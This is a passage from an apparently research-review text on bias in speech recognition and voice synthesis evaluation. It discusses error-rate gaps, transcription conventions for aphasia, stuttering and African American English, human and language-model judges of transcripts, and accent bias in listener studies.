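| Verbatim | Non-verbatim | 8.76 | 30.44 | 21.68 | 3.5 |
| Non-verbatim | Verbatim | 8.26 | 28.10 | 19.84 | 3.4 |
| Non-verbatim | Non-verbatim | 4.58 | 15.30 | 10.72 | 3.3 |

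In verbatim mode, switching to non-verbatim references widened the gap in error rate between speakers with non-fluent aphasia and control speakers by 60%, from 13.50 points to 21.68. Choi and colleagues report only differences, but the ratio between the two groups' error rates fell, from about 4.3 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. It fell because the non-verbatim references raised the error rate by 74% for speakers with non-fluent aphasia and more than doubled it for control speakers.

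In the bottom half of the table, where the recogniser's output was non-verbatim, the gap was almost twice as large against verbatim references as against non-verbatim ones. The gap grows when the output and the reference differ in style, whichever of the two is verbatim. This makes sense because verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts differ more for people who hesitate more.

Speakers with non-fluent aphasia had the higher error rate whichever convention was used. The gap ranged from 10.72 to 23.60 points across the five Rev configurations and three sets of references. With only 12 of those speakers and no margins of error, the size of any one gap is uncertain. The change from 13.50 to 21.68 is more certain, because both figures come from the same people and the same output.

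### Epistemic Injustice Distance

Choi and colleagues propose a measure of what a group loses when evaluators insist on one convention. They call it Epistemic Injustice Distance, or EID. For a group $g$ and an enforced convention $p^{\star}$,

$$\text{EID}_g = \text{average over recordings of } \left[\text{WER}_{p^{\star}} - \min_{p}\, \text{WER}_{p}\right]$$

The second term is the lowest WER that the same output gets under any accepted convention. EID is therefore zero if the enforced convention is also the most favourable one. For the recogniser in verbatim mode, with non-verbatim references enforced:

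$$\text{Non-fluent aphasia: } 30.44 - 17.53 = 12.91$$

$$\text{Control: } 8.76 - 4.03 = 4.73$$

$$\text{Difference: } 12.91 - 4.73 = 8.18$$

Choi and colleagues read the 8.18 points as an extra burden that the choice of reference puts on speakers with non-fluent aphasia.

Choi and colleagues define EID recording by recording but calculate it from group averages. The best convention can differ between recordings, so the averages probably make each group's EID too small, and the difference between groups could be too large or too small. When the same convention is best for both groups, that difference equals the change in the ordinary gap, here 21.68 − 13.50 = 8.18, which an auditor could already get by scoring the system twice. Like the gap, EID depends on subtraction. It is zero for a recogniser that returns no text, since every convention gives that a WER of 100%. Choi and colleagues accept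 this because they want to isolate the effect of the convention from failures of recognition.

By definition, the difference in EID between groups can be negative, but Choi and colleagues' example is weak evidence of a negative value. For the newer Rev recogniser in legal mode, they report an EID of 4.89 points for control speakers and 3.52 for speakers with non-fluent aphasia, a difference of −1.37. They take this to mean that enforcing non-verbatim references would burden control speakers more. They explain that legal references suit control speakers best and verbatim ones suit speakers with non-fluent aphasia best, but their results list legal as the best convention for both. If legal is best for both, the difference in EID should equal the change in the gap between the groups when non-verbatim references replace legal ones. They give that gap as 14.45 points against legal references and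 15.26 against non-verbatim ones, a change of +0.81, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

### Reporting a range

Choi and colleagues propose WER-Range, which gives the lowest and highest WER across the accepted conventions. The recogniser in verbatim mode would get "9.81% to 17.38%" instead of either figure alone. They reject averaging the conventions because a system that ranges from 10% to 14% and one that ranges from 5% to 19% would both average 12% (taking the midpoint), although the second system's WER depends far more on the reference.

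Publishing a range makes sense for a general-purpose recogniser whose uses nobody can predict, but it is less helpful to a customer who knows what the text is for. Someone who wants clean minutes of meetings would get the 17.38% end of this recogniser's range, but couldn't learn that from the range alone. Choi and colleagues also suggest listing each figure with its convention, which seems better. At the very least, they want developers to write "15% (non-verbatim)" instead of "15%", which takes no extra work.

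Producing several transcripts costs money, so Choi and colleagues suggest starting with 10–20% of the recordings and going further only if the range is wide. They also suggest that simple rules could turn one careful verbatim transcript into the other styles. McNamara and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since their rules removed only part of the difference between verbatim and non-verbatim text.

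### Is it an injustice?

Choi and colleagues call reliance on a single convention "reference monism" and argue that it is an epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. In the form they think applies to the evaluation of speech recognisers, people can't make sense of an experience, or get others to understand it, because their group had no part in shaping the shared concepts. Fricker's main example is sexual harassment before it had a name. Choi and colleagues argue that speech clinicians have conventions that treat hesitations and repairs as meaningful, but evaluators ignore these conventions and score against clean text.

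A difficulty with this argument is that a clean reference marks down the recogniser, not the speaker, for printing words that a reader of clean text doesn't want. If a woman with aphasia dictates an email to her sister and the software types out every false start, she has to delete them all. A high WER against a clean reference describes her experience better than a low WER against a verbatim one. A larger reported gap might even help her by giving the developer a reason to fix the problem.

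So it matters what speakers want, and Choi and colleagues didn't ask them. The closest evidence comes from people who stutter, who also repeat sounds and restart words. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The people who stutter generally rated clean transcription as more useful than verbatim. The clinicians preferred verbatim because they need the disfluencies (repetitions, blocks and fillers) to assess patients and plan therapy.

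An earlier survey of 61 people who stutter fits this (Lea, Huang and colleagues, *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, 2023). One respondent complained that in dictated text messages "all my disfluencies are written down", and said they had to type the message instead.

Neither survey covered aphasia, where it can be much harder to tell what the speaker meant to say, and a clean transcript might include words they didn't intend. The newer survey's 40 respondents were volunteers reached through clinicians' networks, and most rated their stutter as mild to moderate. Still, the results suggest that not every penalty from a clean reference wrongs the speaker.

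Choi and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say their argument is about how evaluators score systems, and that a product may still give its users clean text. But the main reason to score a system is to learn how well its output will serve somebody. If the output is meant to be clean, it's hard to see how evaluators wrong a speaker by checking that it is.

The charge is stronger when people choose a system for one purpose by a score that suits another. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 recognisers on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter. Canary-1B-v2 had the lowest WER against clean references, at 13.85%. Against verbatim references its WER was 21.95%, while another NVIDIA recogniser, which ranked only fifth against clean references, had 17.20%. A therapist who chose Canary-1B-v2 for its clean-reference score would get a noticeably worse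 record of a patient's stutter, and could not tell this from a table headed "WER".

Who writes the labelling rules also matters. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) notes that people who stutter have often supplied recordings for research but have had minimal influence on the guidelines for labelling them. This lack of influence is closer to what Fricker had in mind, and it would be a fair complaint even if the guidelines suited most speakers. EID can't detect it, because the formula compares error rates regardless of who chose the conventions.

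### When the transcriber corrects the speaker

Many speakers want each "um" left out of a transcript. Changing their grammar is more questionable, because it can change what they said. In the earlier example, "she be working late on Friday" came out as "she is working late Friday", for a WER of 33%. If the transcriber had also "corrected" the habitual "be" to "is", the WER would have been only 17%, because the one mistake that changed the meaning would have counted as correct. An audit that used such references would probably understate how badly the recogniser served speakers of African American English.

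Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, looked for this kind of rewriting by comparing six transcripts of each interview in a 10-hour set with African American speakers. Linguists familiar with the dialect made the original transcript. Three more came from commercial transcribers, including one requested from people used to African American accents, and two came from speech recognisers.

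When one human transcript was scored against another as if it were a recogniser's output, the WER was between 10% and 20%. The recognisers' scores changed by about 5 points depending on which human transcript served as the reference. Heuser and colleagues tested for several categories of difference between the human transcripts. The largest was how much hesitation to keep, and the second largest was dialect grammar. According to McNamara and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, the categories together covered just under 30% of all the differences. The rest could include mishearings, typing errors and other matters of style.

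Heuser and colleagues suspect that Rev's transcribers tended to standardise the grammar. Rev told them in its style guide to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". For a sentence like "she be working", a transcriber could easily read those two instructions as conflicting.

This study did not compare African American speakers with any other group, so it doesn't show that transcription style drives much of the measured disparity for them, although Choi and colleagues cite it for that claim. A different style could raise or lower the WER on the same recordings while the gap to white speakers grew, shrank or stayed the same.

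The effect could be large for some features. Mojarad and Tang found that leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the WER of the whole utterance. They used the linguists' transcripts, which record the omission. If some of those errors came from recognisers writing "she is happy", a transcriber who also added the "is" would have removed them from the score without making the recogniser's output any more faithful to what the speaker said.

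### What fixing a convention settles

Anyone who scores the same stored output against the same stored reference, using the same alignment program and the same spelling and punctuation rules, will get the same WER. But this reproducibility depends on reusing that reference, because two transcripts made under the same convention can differ. In the study by Heuser and colleagues, the two most similar human transcripts both came from Rev under one style guide, yet differed by about 10%. An auditor who ordered new references under the same rules should therefore expect somewhat different error rates.

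Most words are not in dispute, though. On the podcasts that McNamara and colleagues used, the verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts agreed on more than nine-tenths of the words counted in the merged reference. Wagner and colleagues offer a score that uses such shared words, the share of the speaker's intended words that are missing from the output. For Whisper on the TED-LIUM talks, it was 3.8% whichever reference they used. But the score ignores extra words, so it would not penalise a sentence that the recogniser invented, any more than it would a correctly heard "um".

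Choosing the convention is a judgement, but people can often settle it by asking what the text is for. A speech therapist and someone dictating an email want different transcripts. Knowing the purpose helps much less with judging bias, because people who agree on what a recogniser is for can still disagree about whether a gap between groups is unfair.

The error rate is therefore firmer than any bias figure built on it, but it is less firm for some speakers than for others. For a fluent speaker giving a prepared talk, the transcription convention shifts the WER by a point or two. For people with non-fluent aphasia, it shifted one recogniser's WER by almost 13 points. This shift is nearly as large as the 13.50-point WER gap between these speakers and the controls when Choi and colleagues scored the same output against verbatim references.

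## Do people judge a flawed transcript as the error rate does?

Word error rate (WER) counts every wrong word equally. Researchers have tested whether readers agree by showing them two faulty transcripts of a sentence and asking which is better. Other experiments show people a talk with faulty subtitles and ask what they think of the speaker. These experiments matter for bias because viewers could judge speakers by mistakes the speakers didn't make.

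### Choosing between two bad transcripts

HATS, a French dataset first released in 2023, records 7,150 human choices between two faulty transcripts. Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2026) built it by running ten recognisers on radio and television broadcasts and selecting 1,000 utterances, each with two faulty transcripts from different recognisers. The 143 raters were volunteers fluent in French, and at least seven of them judged each pair. They saw the correct text alongside the two transcripts and had to choose one of the two. They heard no audio, and nobody told them what makes a transcript good.

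One of the correct texts was "et on découvre les spectateurs" ("and they discover the spectators"). One recogniser left out "et", and another replaced "spectateurs" with "spectacles" ("shows"). Each made one error in five words, so both transcripts have a WER of 20%, although only the second error changes what the sentence is about.

The character error rate (CER) applies the WER formula to characters instead of words. Leaving out "et" and its space counts as three character errors out of 30, and the "spectacles" error counts as four, so the CERs are 10% and 13%. The transcript that most readers would presumably choose therefore has the lower CER, but only because the more harmful error happens to be slightly longer.

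Other metrics are designed to measure meaning directly. SemDist uses a language model to convert the correct text and the transcript into embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to represent their meaning. The score is a distance based on the angle between the two embeddings, so spelling differences affect the score only if they change the embeddings.

A metric agrees with the raters on a pair if it gives a better score to the transcript that most of them chose. Its agreement rate is the share of pairs where this happens, and a tie counts as a failure. Since some pairs are close to a coin toss, Bañeras Roux and colleagues also calculated how united the raters were. If $A$ raters chose one transcript and $B$ chose the other, the consensus is

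$$\frac{\max(A,B)}{A+B}$$

In a five-to-two vote, 71% of the raters agree. The raters were unanimous on 371 of the 1,000 pairs. Seven people guessing at random would be unanimous less than 2% of the time, so these choices reflect something that readers share.

Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, gave the same task to general-purpose language models. Their prompt contained one worked example, then the correct text and the two transcripts. It asked the model to explain its reasoning and end with A or B. These are the agreement rates, in percent:

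| Metric or model | Unanimous pairs | Ties on unanimous pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63 | 23 | 49 |
| CER | 77 | 17 | 60 |
| SemDist (best version) | 90 | 0 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92 | – | 78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94 | – | 79 |

WER does badly here largely because of ties. The transcript that the raters rejected had the better WER in only 14% of the unanimous pairs. Without the ties, WER matches the raters' choice on 82% of the remaining pairs and CER on 93%, slightly above SemDist's 90% (though each figure then covers different pairs). Ties are probably also more common in HATS than in ordinary use, because the selection deliberately included pairs with equal WER. So the 63% is a score on a hard test and doesn't mean that WER is wrong about a third of all transcripts.

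An English version of the dataset, HATS-en, used a random sample instead. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) collected choices from 119 people on 1,000 pairs of transcripts of read audiobooks. When people chose unanimously, WER matched their choice 75% of the time and CER 86%. The best version of SemDist did better than CER, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Sharma and colleagues recommend reporting CER by default, with a meaning-based metric as a second check. That seems reasonable, since CER takes very little computation and anyone can see how it is calculated.

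### How good is a language model as a judge?

GPT-4.1 matched the majority of raters on 94% of the unanimous French pairs and 79% of all the French pairs, but people disagree on the harder pairs too. Based on the published spread of votes, a single rater sided with the majority roughly 83% of the time, counting that rater's own vote, so GPT-4.1 did about as well as one more volunteer would have. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 50% on the unanimous pairs.

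Language models can also be sensitive to the order of the options. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) deals with this by swapping the order and combining several rounds of judgements. The human raters of HATS-en had a milder form of the problem, leaning 5% towards the first transcript when the two were close in quality.

A preference between two transcripts shows little about how bad either one is. To assess severity, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, also asked models to label single transcripts as identical, useful, bad or incomprehensible. They acknowledge that HATS contains no human labels of this kind, so they could check the models' labels only against SemDist scores.

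Severity also depends on what the reader needs the text for. In a medical transcript, a misspelt greeting and a wrong drug name might both annoy a reader, but only the wrong drug name could change a treatment. *WER is Unaware* (2025) asked clinicians to rate errors in transcripts of conversations with patients by their effect on clinical understanding. This is a narrower question than which transcript is better, but it is more closely related to harm.

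### Raters from outside the dialect

A metric used to audit bias should match readers' judgements equally well for every speaker group. Neither HATS nor HATS-en reports results by speaker group, and their recordings, which come from broadcasts and audiobooks, probably contain little of the speech that recognisers handle worst. Bañeras Roux and colleagues warn that optimising recognisers for one set of raters' perceptions could be unfair if other people perceive errors differently.

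The habitual "be" of African American English gives an idea of what could go wrong. For "she be working late on Friday", compare these two transcripts:

- she is working late on Friday
- she be working late Friday

Suppose a speaker says "she be working late on Friday", and one transcript reads "she is working late on Friday" while another reads "she be working late Friday". Each has one error in six words, so the word error rate is 17% for both. Only the version with "is" changes the meaning, but a rater who doesn't know habitual "be" could easily prefer it because it reads as correct standard English. The character error rate would also favor that version, since changing "be" to "is" alters two characters and dropping "on" with its space removes three. If all seven raters came from outside the dialect, they might well be unanimous, and the pair would then count among the dataset's clearest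 cases.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders misunderstand the dialect this badly, although it comes from people transcribing speech, not rating transcripts. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested court reporters in Philadelphia, who must be at least 95% accurate to be certified. According to Vice, 27 reporters each transcribed 83 sentences from nine speakers of African American English. They got 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the full sentences right, by the first author's own account (Language Jones, *Testifying While Black*). Their errors changed the content in 31% of the transcriptions (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly*, 2019).

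One of the sentences was "That cop partner been got transferred". Stress on "been" means the transfer happened long ago. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that a court reporter wrote "That cop partner, Ben, got transferred", which reads naturally but introduces a nonexistent man named Ben.

A rater in a study like HATS would have the correct text and would see that "been" had become "Ben", but might not know what meaning the sentence had lost. Jones and colleagues found that the court reporters often could not show that they understood what the speakers were saying. A rater with the same difficulty would have little basis for judging how serious the error was.

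Recruiting Black raters wouldn't be enough. According to Jones, the reporters' race made no significant difference to their accuracy, although The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Black reporters scored higher at paraphrasing. It would be safer to have raters paraphrase a few sentences in the dialect and admit those who get them right. The text treated as correct also needs checking. Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, found that both human and AI transcription services made more mistakes with Black English than with Standard American English, and that the mistakes often changed or obscured meaning in legally relevant ways.

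WER can also overstate how badly a system transcribes a dialect. Swiss German has no standard written form, so people usually write Standard German, and Whisper transcribes Swiss German speech into it too. *Does Whisper Understand Swiss German?* (Dolev, Lutz and Aepli, 2024) tested Whisper on mock clinical interviews and found a WER of 33% to 37%. Yet 28 native speakers of German or Swiss German rated the output 4.36 out of 5 on average for keeping the meaning. Many of the "errors" were probably acceptable translations that differed from the reference. The raters also caught serious mistakes that add little to WER. The sentence they rated worst said that the speaker usually ate "something huge" in the evening, when she had said "something small".

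This survey has some of the same gaps as HATS. The raters compared Whisper's output with the researchers' Standard German translation, so they didn't need to know the dialect, and Dolev and colleagues don't report separate ratings for those who did. Four of the 16 transcripts also contained a sentence that nobody had said. In one, a woman talking about her mother's death appears to mention "my wife, whom I loved so much". Raters who compare matched pairs of sentences could easily miss an invented sentence because it has no counterpart.

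Even with suitable raters for every group, a dataset like HATS would not show whether a metric is equally harsh on each group. HATS compares two transcripts of the same sentence, while an audit compares transcripts of different people saying different things. A metric could rank each speaker's transcripts correctly and still be consistently harsher on one group, for example because its language model was trained on less of that group's dialect. To check for this, researchers would need human ratings of how severe the errors are, on a scale that means the same thing for every group.

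### When viewers mark down the speaker

Readers in these studies judge a text without meeting the speaker, but people watching subtitled speech see the errors while they form an opinion of the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription*, Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026) used a preregistered experiment, whose plan they published in advance, to measure how these errors affect that opinion.

The researchers took one-minute clips from four TED talks given in India by South Asian men. They replaced each man's voice with a synthetic one, in either an Indian or an American accent, and left the video unchanged. They also prepared accurate and faulty subtitles for each clip. The faulty subtitles were real output from Google Meet, with a word error rate between 21% and 39%, and were identical for both accents.

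The 207 viewers, all in the United States, each heard only one of the accents. They watched one clip with accurate subtitles and a different clip with faulty ones, in random order. After each clip they rated how clearly the speaker articulated and how knowledgeable he seemed. The average of the two ratings, from 1 to 5, is the speaker score:

| Accent | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
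| Indian English | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| American English | 3.88 | 3.43 |

In a statistical model that allowed for differences between viewers, accurate subtitles raised ratings by 0.451 points (standard error 0.082, z = 5.49, p < 0.001, 95% interval 0.290 to 0.612). Viewers rated the speakers as less clear and less knowledgeable when the subtitles were faulty, although the subtitles did not change the sound. Ratings of the talk's content fell too, by 0.34 points for the Indian accent and 0.46 for the American one (p < 0.001 for the effect of subtitles).

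Accent made no detectable difference to the speaker score (−0.056 points, z = −0.52, p = 0.60). The size of the penalty didn't differ detectably between accents either (0.001 points, standard error 0.122, z = 0.007, p = 0.995). However, the penalties in the table, 0.50 and 0.45, differ by about 0.05 points, not 0.001. The model's coefficients imply a score of about 3.93 for the Indian accent with accurate subtitles, so the published 3.98 may be a misprint.

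### From an equal penalty to an unequal burden

Kadoma and colleagues conclude that speakers whose accents cause more recognition errors are likely to suffer more from this penalty, even if viewers treat every accent alike. The argument has three steps. Faulty subtitles lower a speaker's rating by some amount $d$, whoever is speaking. Recognisers produce faulty subtitles for a larger share of talks in some groups than in others. If $q_g$ is that share for group $g$, then

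$$\text{average loss for group } g = q_g \times d$$

With $d$ at 0.45, a group with faulty subtitles on 40% of its talks loses 0.18 points on average, and a group with faulty subtitles on 10% loses 0.045. The first group loses four times as much even though viewers are equally harsh on both.

The experiment supports only the claim about $d$. Google Meet's error rates in its recordings were nearly equal, with an average WER of 30.7% on the Indian-accented voices and 31.4% on the American-accented ones. Evidence for unequal errors has to come from audits such as the one by Metzger and colleagues.

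It's also unclear how far the 0.45 applies to better recognisers. Kadoma and colleagues compared perfect subtitles with ones that had roughly a third of their words wrong. If one group's subtitles have a WER of 4% and another's have 8%, viewers might penalise the second group slightly, or they might not notice the difference.

The evidence that faulty subtitles hurt speakers with both accents equally is weaker than the evidence that they hurt speakers at all. The 95% interval for the difference in penalty runs from −0.24 to 0.24, so the penalty could be 50% larger for one accent than for the other. Kadoma and colleagues acknowledge that giving each viewer only one accent reduced their power to detect such effects. The accents were also hard to tell apart. In a separate test, listeners rated how American the voices sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the Indian-accented voices 18 and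 the "American" ones only 27. The experiment therefore mostly compared two accents that sounded foreign to Americans. All the speakers were South Asian men, and viewers might react differently to women or to other accents.

### Whom do listeners blame?

An earlier experiment had a much stronger contrast between accents. For *Is the Same Performance Really the Same?*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024) recorded five native and five non-native speakers of English reading the same script about the brain. They added captions with a WER of 5%, 15% or 30%, using the same errors for every speaker, and showed the captions on a mostly black screen. Each of 420 listeners watched one video and answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

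Listeners' ratings of the captioning system's quality fell as the error rate rose, from 5.26 at a WER of 5% to 4.60 at 15% and 3.37 at 30%, with no significant difference between native and non-native speakers. People can evidently tell a good recogniser from a bad one when the gap is this large, even though WER often doesn't distinguish between two versions of a sentence.

Other answers did depend on the speaker. Listeners found the captions more useful for non-native speakers (5.05 against 4.10). When the speaker was non-native, they also blamed the speaker more for the errors (4.90 against 3.28) and the AI less (3.86 against 5.10). The captions were identical, so this difference in blame arose even though the error rates were equal.

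Kim and colleagues can't show that accent alone caused the difference, because they gave native speakers' videos to listeners who knew the accent well and non-native speakers' videos to listeners who didn't. They chose this pairing because it is the usual situation. Listeners who know Vietnamese English well might find captions less useful for a Vietnamese speaker and blame the speaker less. The blame could also be partly correct, since recognisers do make more errors with unfamiliar accents, although the researchers chose the errors in this experiment.

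The two experiments gave different results on whether errors damage the speaker's reputation. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a higher WER had no significant effect on how expert, reliable or skilled the speaker seemed. Kadoma and colleagues suggest that they found an effect because they controlled for the speaker's appearance and delivery. This explanation is not very convincing, because Kim and colleagues showed no faces and tested every speaker at all three error rates. A more likely reason is that Kadoma and colleagues' viewers each saw both accurate and faulty subtitles, which made the contrast obvious and the statistics more sensitive. Their comparison also started from perfect subtitles, while even the best captions in the earlier study had errors.

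Kim and colleagues also compared native speakers whose captions had a WER of 5% with non-native speakers whose captions had a WER of 30%, to imitate the gaps in real products. Listeners gave the system's quality a median rating of 3 for the non-native speakers and 6 for the native speakers, but they found the two sets of captions about equally useful, probably because even poor captions help with an unfamiliar accent. A company that asked its customers only whether the captions were useful could therefore miss a sixfold difference in error rates.

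## What do listening tests show when listeners have biases of their own?

Listeners in the experiment by Kim and colleagues blamed non-native speakers for caption errors that the researchers had inserted. Developers of synthetic voices depend even more heavily on listeners because they have no reference transcript to score against, and the people on their listening panels may already have opinions about accents.

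### Rating and comparing

For a mean opinion score (MOS), listeners rate clips one at a time. In an XAB test, they hear a reference clip, X, and two candidates, A and B, and pick the candidate that is closer to X in some respect, such as accent. Listeners don't have to share a rating scale, on which one person's 4 can be another's 3. But the test only ranks the candidates, so a voice can be chosen in every comparison and still have a poor accent.

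In *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked whether XAB tests can detect a badly imitated accent. The reference was a recording of a woman from Edinburgh. One candidate was an Edinburgh man's own speech, which a program had analysed and rebuilt with slight flaws. The other was an imitation of him by XTTS, a voice cloner that makes noticeable mistakes with accents. All three clips had the same words, and because the reference was a woman and the candidates were male, listeners were less likely to mistake a similar voice for a similar accent. Since one candidate was essentially real Edinburgh speech, the researchers knew which answer to expect.

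The ordinary test failed, with fifteen listeners who were born and lived in Scotland choosing the real speech no more than about half the time. Listeners did better with a transcript, and better still when they had to highlight the letters where they heard a difference in accent, such as the "tt" in "bottle". Zhong and colleagues also replaced anyone who couldn't say where the reference speaker came from. With all these changes, listeners chose the real speech 64.1% of the time, and as few as five listeners were enough for a statistically significant result.

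Highlighting lengthened the test from 18.5 minutes to 30.6, so for a common accent it costs about as much as recruiting more listeners. Highlighting is more useful for accents with few available listeners. Even in the best version, people from Scotland preferred the imitation in over a third of comparisons. A developer who ran only the ordinary test might have concluded that XTTS reproduced the accent well.

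### How many listeners a test needs

Suppose a developer has one voice for Indian customers and another for American customers, and wants to know whether each group likes its own voice equally. Two separate panels rate the two voices. The number of independent ratings each panel needs is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a difference of size $\delta$. To detect 0.2 points when the standard deviation is 1:

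$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 1}{0.04} = 392$$

These 392 ratings would have to come from 392 different people. In practice each listener rates many clips, and a strict listener is strict with most of them. If each person gives $k$ ratings and two ratings from the same person have correlation $\rho$, the number of ratings must grow by a factor of $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With 20 ratings per listener and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so each panel needs about 2,630 ratings, or 132 listeners.

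Playing more clips to each listener barely helps. Even if everyone rated an unlimited number of clips, each panel would still need about 118 people (0.3 × 392). For this reason, Zhong and colleagues calculate their margins of error over listeners instead of sentences.

If the same people rate both voices, their general strictness cancels out. Under the same assumptions, about 14 listeners would be enough if each rated 20 clips of each voice. But this figure assumes that each listener is equally strict with both voices. If listeners vary in how much they dislike one of the accents, a test for accent bias would need more listeners.

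The number of voices also matters. A panel of 132 people who all hear the same Nigerian voice can give a precise score for that voice, but not for Nigerian voices in general.

### Natural voices with the wrong accent

*It's not a representation of me* (Michel, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) combines ratings with interviews to study Speechify and ElevenLabs, two commercial services that offer ready-made synthetic voices and can also clone a customer's own. The researchers had 58 ready-made voices, labelled American, British, African, Australian or Indian, read passages at a third-grade level. They kept the answers of 250 listeners, each of whom heard five voices labelled with the listener's own accent but wasn't told about the match. Listeners guessed each voice's accent from a list of the five and answered nine questions about how natural and intelligible the voice was. The researchers averaged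 the answers to those nine questions into a mean opinion score (MOS).

| Label | Listeners who agreed, Speechify | Listeners who agreed, ElevenLabs | MOS compared with American voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% | – |
| British | 90% | 82% | +0.16 |
| African | 78% | 10% | +0.14 |
| Australian | 81% | 0% | +0.13 |
| Indian | 67% | 12% | +0.07 |

None of the Australian listeners thought that ElevenLabs's "Australian" voices sounded Australian, and most listeners who rejected a label heard an American or British accent instead. The ratings don't reflect this. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant, so the ratings alone suggest that the services handled all five accents about equally well. But none of the nine questions was about whether the accent was right, and an Australian can truthfully call an American voice natural and easy to follow.

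The ratings also don't rule out a gap in quality. Each difference has a standard error of 0.16, so the 95% interval for the Indian voices runs from about −0.24 to +0.38, which includes a gap of 0.2 in either direction. Because each group rated only voices with its own label, a difference between two accents could come from the voices or from the listeners. If Indian listeners were more generous than American ones, that could hide a real gap in quality.

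A second panel of 250 people compared recordings of real speakers with clones of them. On a scale up to 100%, they rated the accuracy of the accent at 78.5% for ElevenLabs and 69% for Speechify, with fairly consistent scores across the five accents. So ElevenLabs was better at copying a real person's accent, even though its accent labels were less convincing. The voices date from 2024, and both products may have changed since.

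Michel and colleagues then interviewed 26 people and played them clones of their own voices. Several said that Speechify had flattened their accent or given them the wrong one. But some who could imagine using a clone for work, for example to deliver a presentation, described the polished, less accented Speechify version as something to aspire to. On a scale of accent accuracy, that change would count as an error whether or not the speaker welcomed it.

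Interviewees also described a problem that correct labels would not solve. One said that people everywhere would recognise a voice assistant's Indian accent, but "it's not a representation of me". Because the assistant offered only one Indian accent, hearing it sometimes felt "like mockery". This voice would presumably pass a test in which listeners name the accent. Another interviewee, who had an African accent, concluded that voice products with only American and British accents were probably "not meant for us".

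The researchers recruited many of the interviewees through personal and professional networks, so the group was probably more international than most speakers of these accents. The interviewees also worried more about practical dangers such as scams than about accent bias. The interviews are good evidence that people have such experiences, but not of how common they are.

### When the voice belongs to the user

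A speech-generating device reads aloud what its user types or selects, so friends and colleagues come to know the user by a synthetic voice. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who use these devices about how well their current voice represents them. Many of the 692 responses appeared to come from people who only wanted the five-dollar payment. To find the genuine users, the researchers put fictitious organisations among the answer choices and asked for proof, such as a photograph of the device. These checks left 53 people and may have excluded some real users who could not or would not send proof.

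On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents gave their voice an average of 3.66 for representing their culture and 3.49 for representing their language. They rated overall satisfaction at 3.42 and the ease of personalising the voice at 2.71. Three-quarters rated the importance of having a voice that reflects their cultural identity at 4 or 5.

The averages hide large differences between groups. Satisfaction was 2.62 among the eight non-binary respondents and 3.56 among everyone else, and 2.70 among the ten people born outside the United States and 3.58 among those born there. These groups are small, and with 22 comparisons, about one result would be expected to look significant by chance. Weinberg and colleagues decline to generalise from the survey, but the comments make the scores easier to understand. One respondent used a child's voice as the closest thing to a gender-neutral one, and said that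 people gave them a hard time about it. Another wrote in Spanish that the device's voice represented them, because they had used it for more than half their life, but that it did not represent their accent.

A panel of strangers could not have judged whether a voice sounded right to Weinberg, who is Argentine and has used a speech-generating device for over 13 years. They might give a Spanish voice from Madrid 4.5 for naturalness, and it would still sound foreign to an Argentine who had to speak through it. Weinberg eventually refined an ElevenLabs voice that sounded right, but after the company updated its model, the voice sometimes changed accent in the middle of a sentence.

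### Do listeners rate the voice or the person they imagine?

In 1960 Wallace Lambert and colleagues at McGill University introduced the matched-guise method to study attitudes to French and English in Montreal. Bilingual speakers read the same passage in each language. Listeners, who believe that every recording comes from a different person, rate each "speaker" for traits such as intelligence and kindness. *Judging Personality from Language Usage* (1968) explains that experimenters never play one speaker's two recordings back to back. Any consistent difference between the two sets of ratings should come from the language, not the speaker.

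In Lambert's experiment, both French-speaking and English-speaking students tended to rate the English recordings higher. Listeners can evidently mark down their own group, so raters recruited because they share a speaker's accent may still be prejudiced against it.

In 1992, Donald Rubin played American undergraduates a recorded lecture in standard American English while showing them a photograph of either an Asian or a white woman. Both groups heard the same recording, but those who saw the Asian woman reported more of a foreign accent and did worse on a test that asked them to fill in words missing from the lecture.

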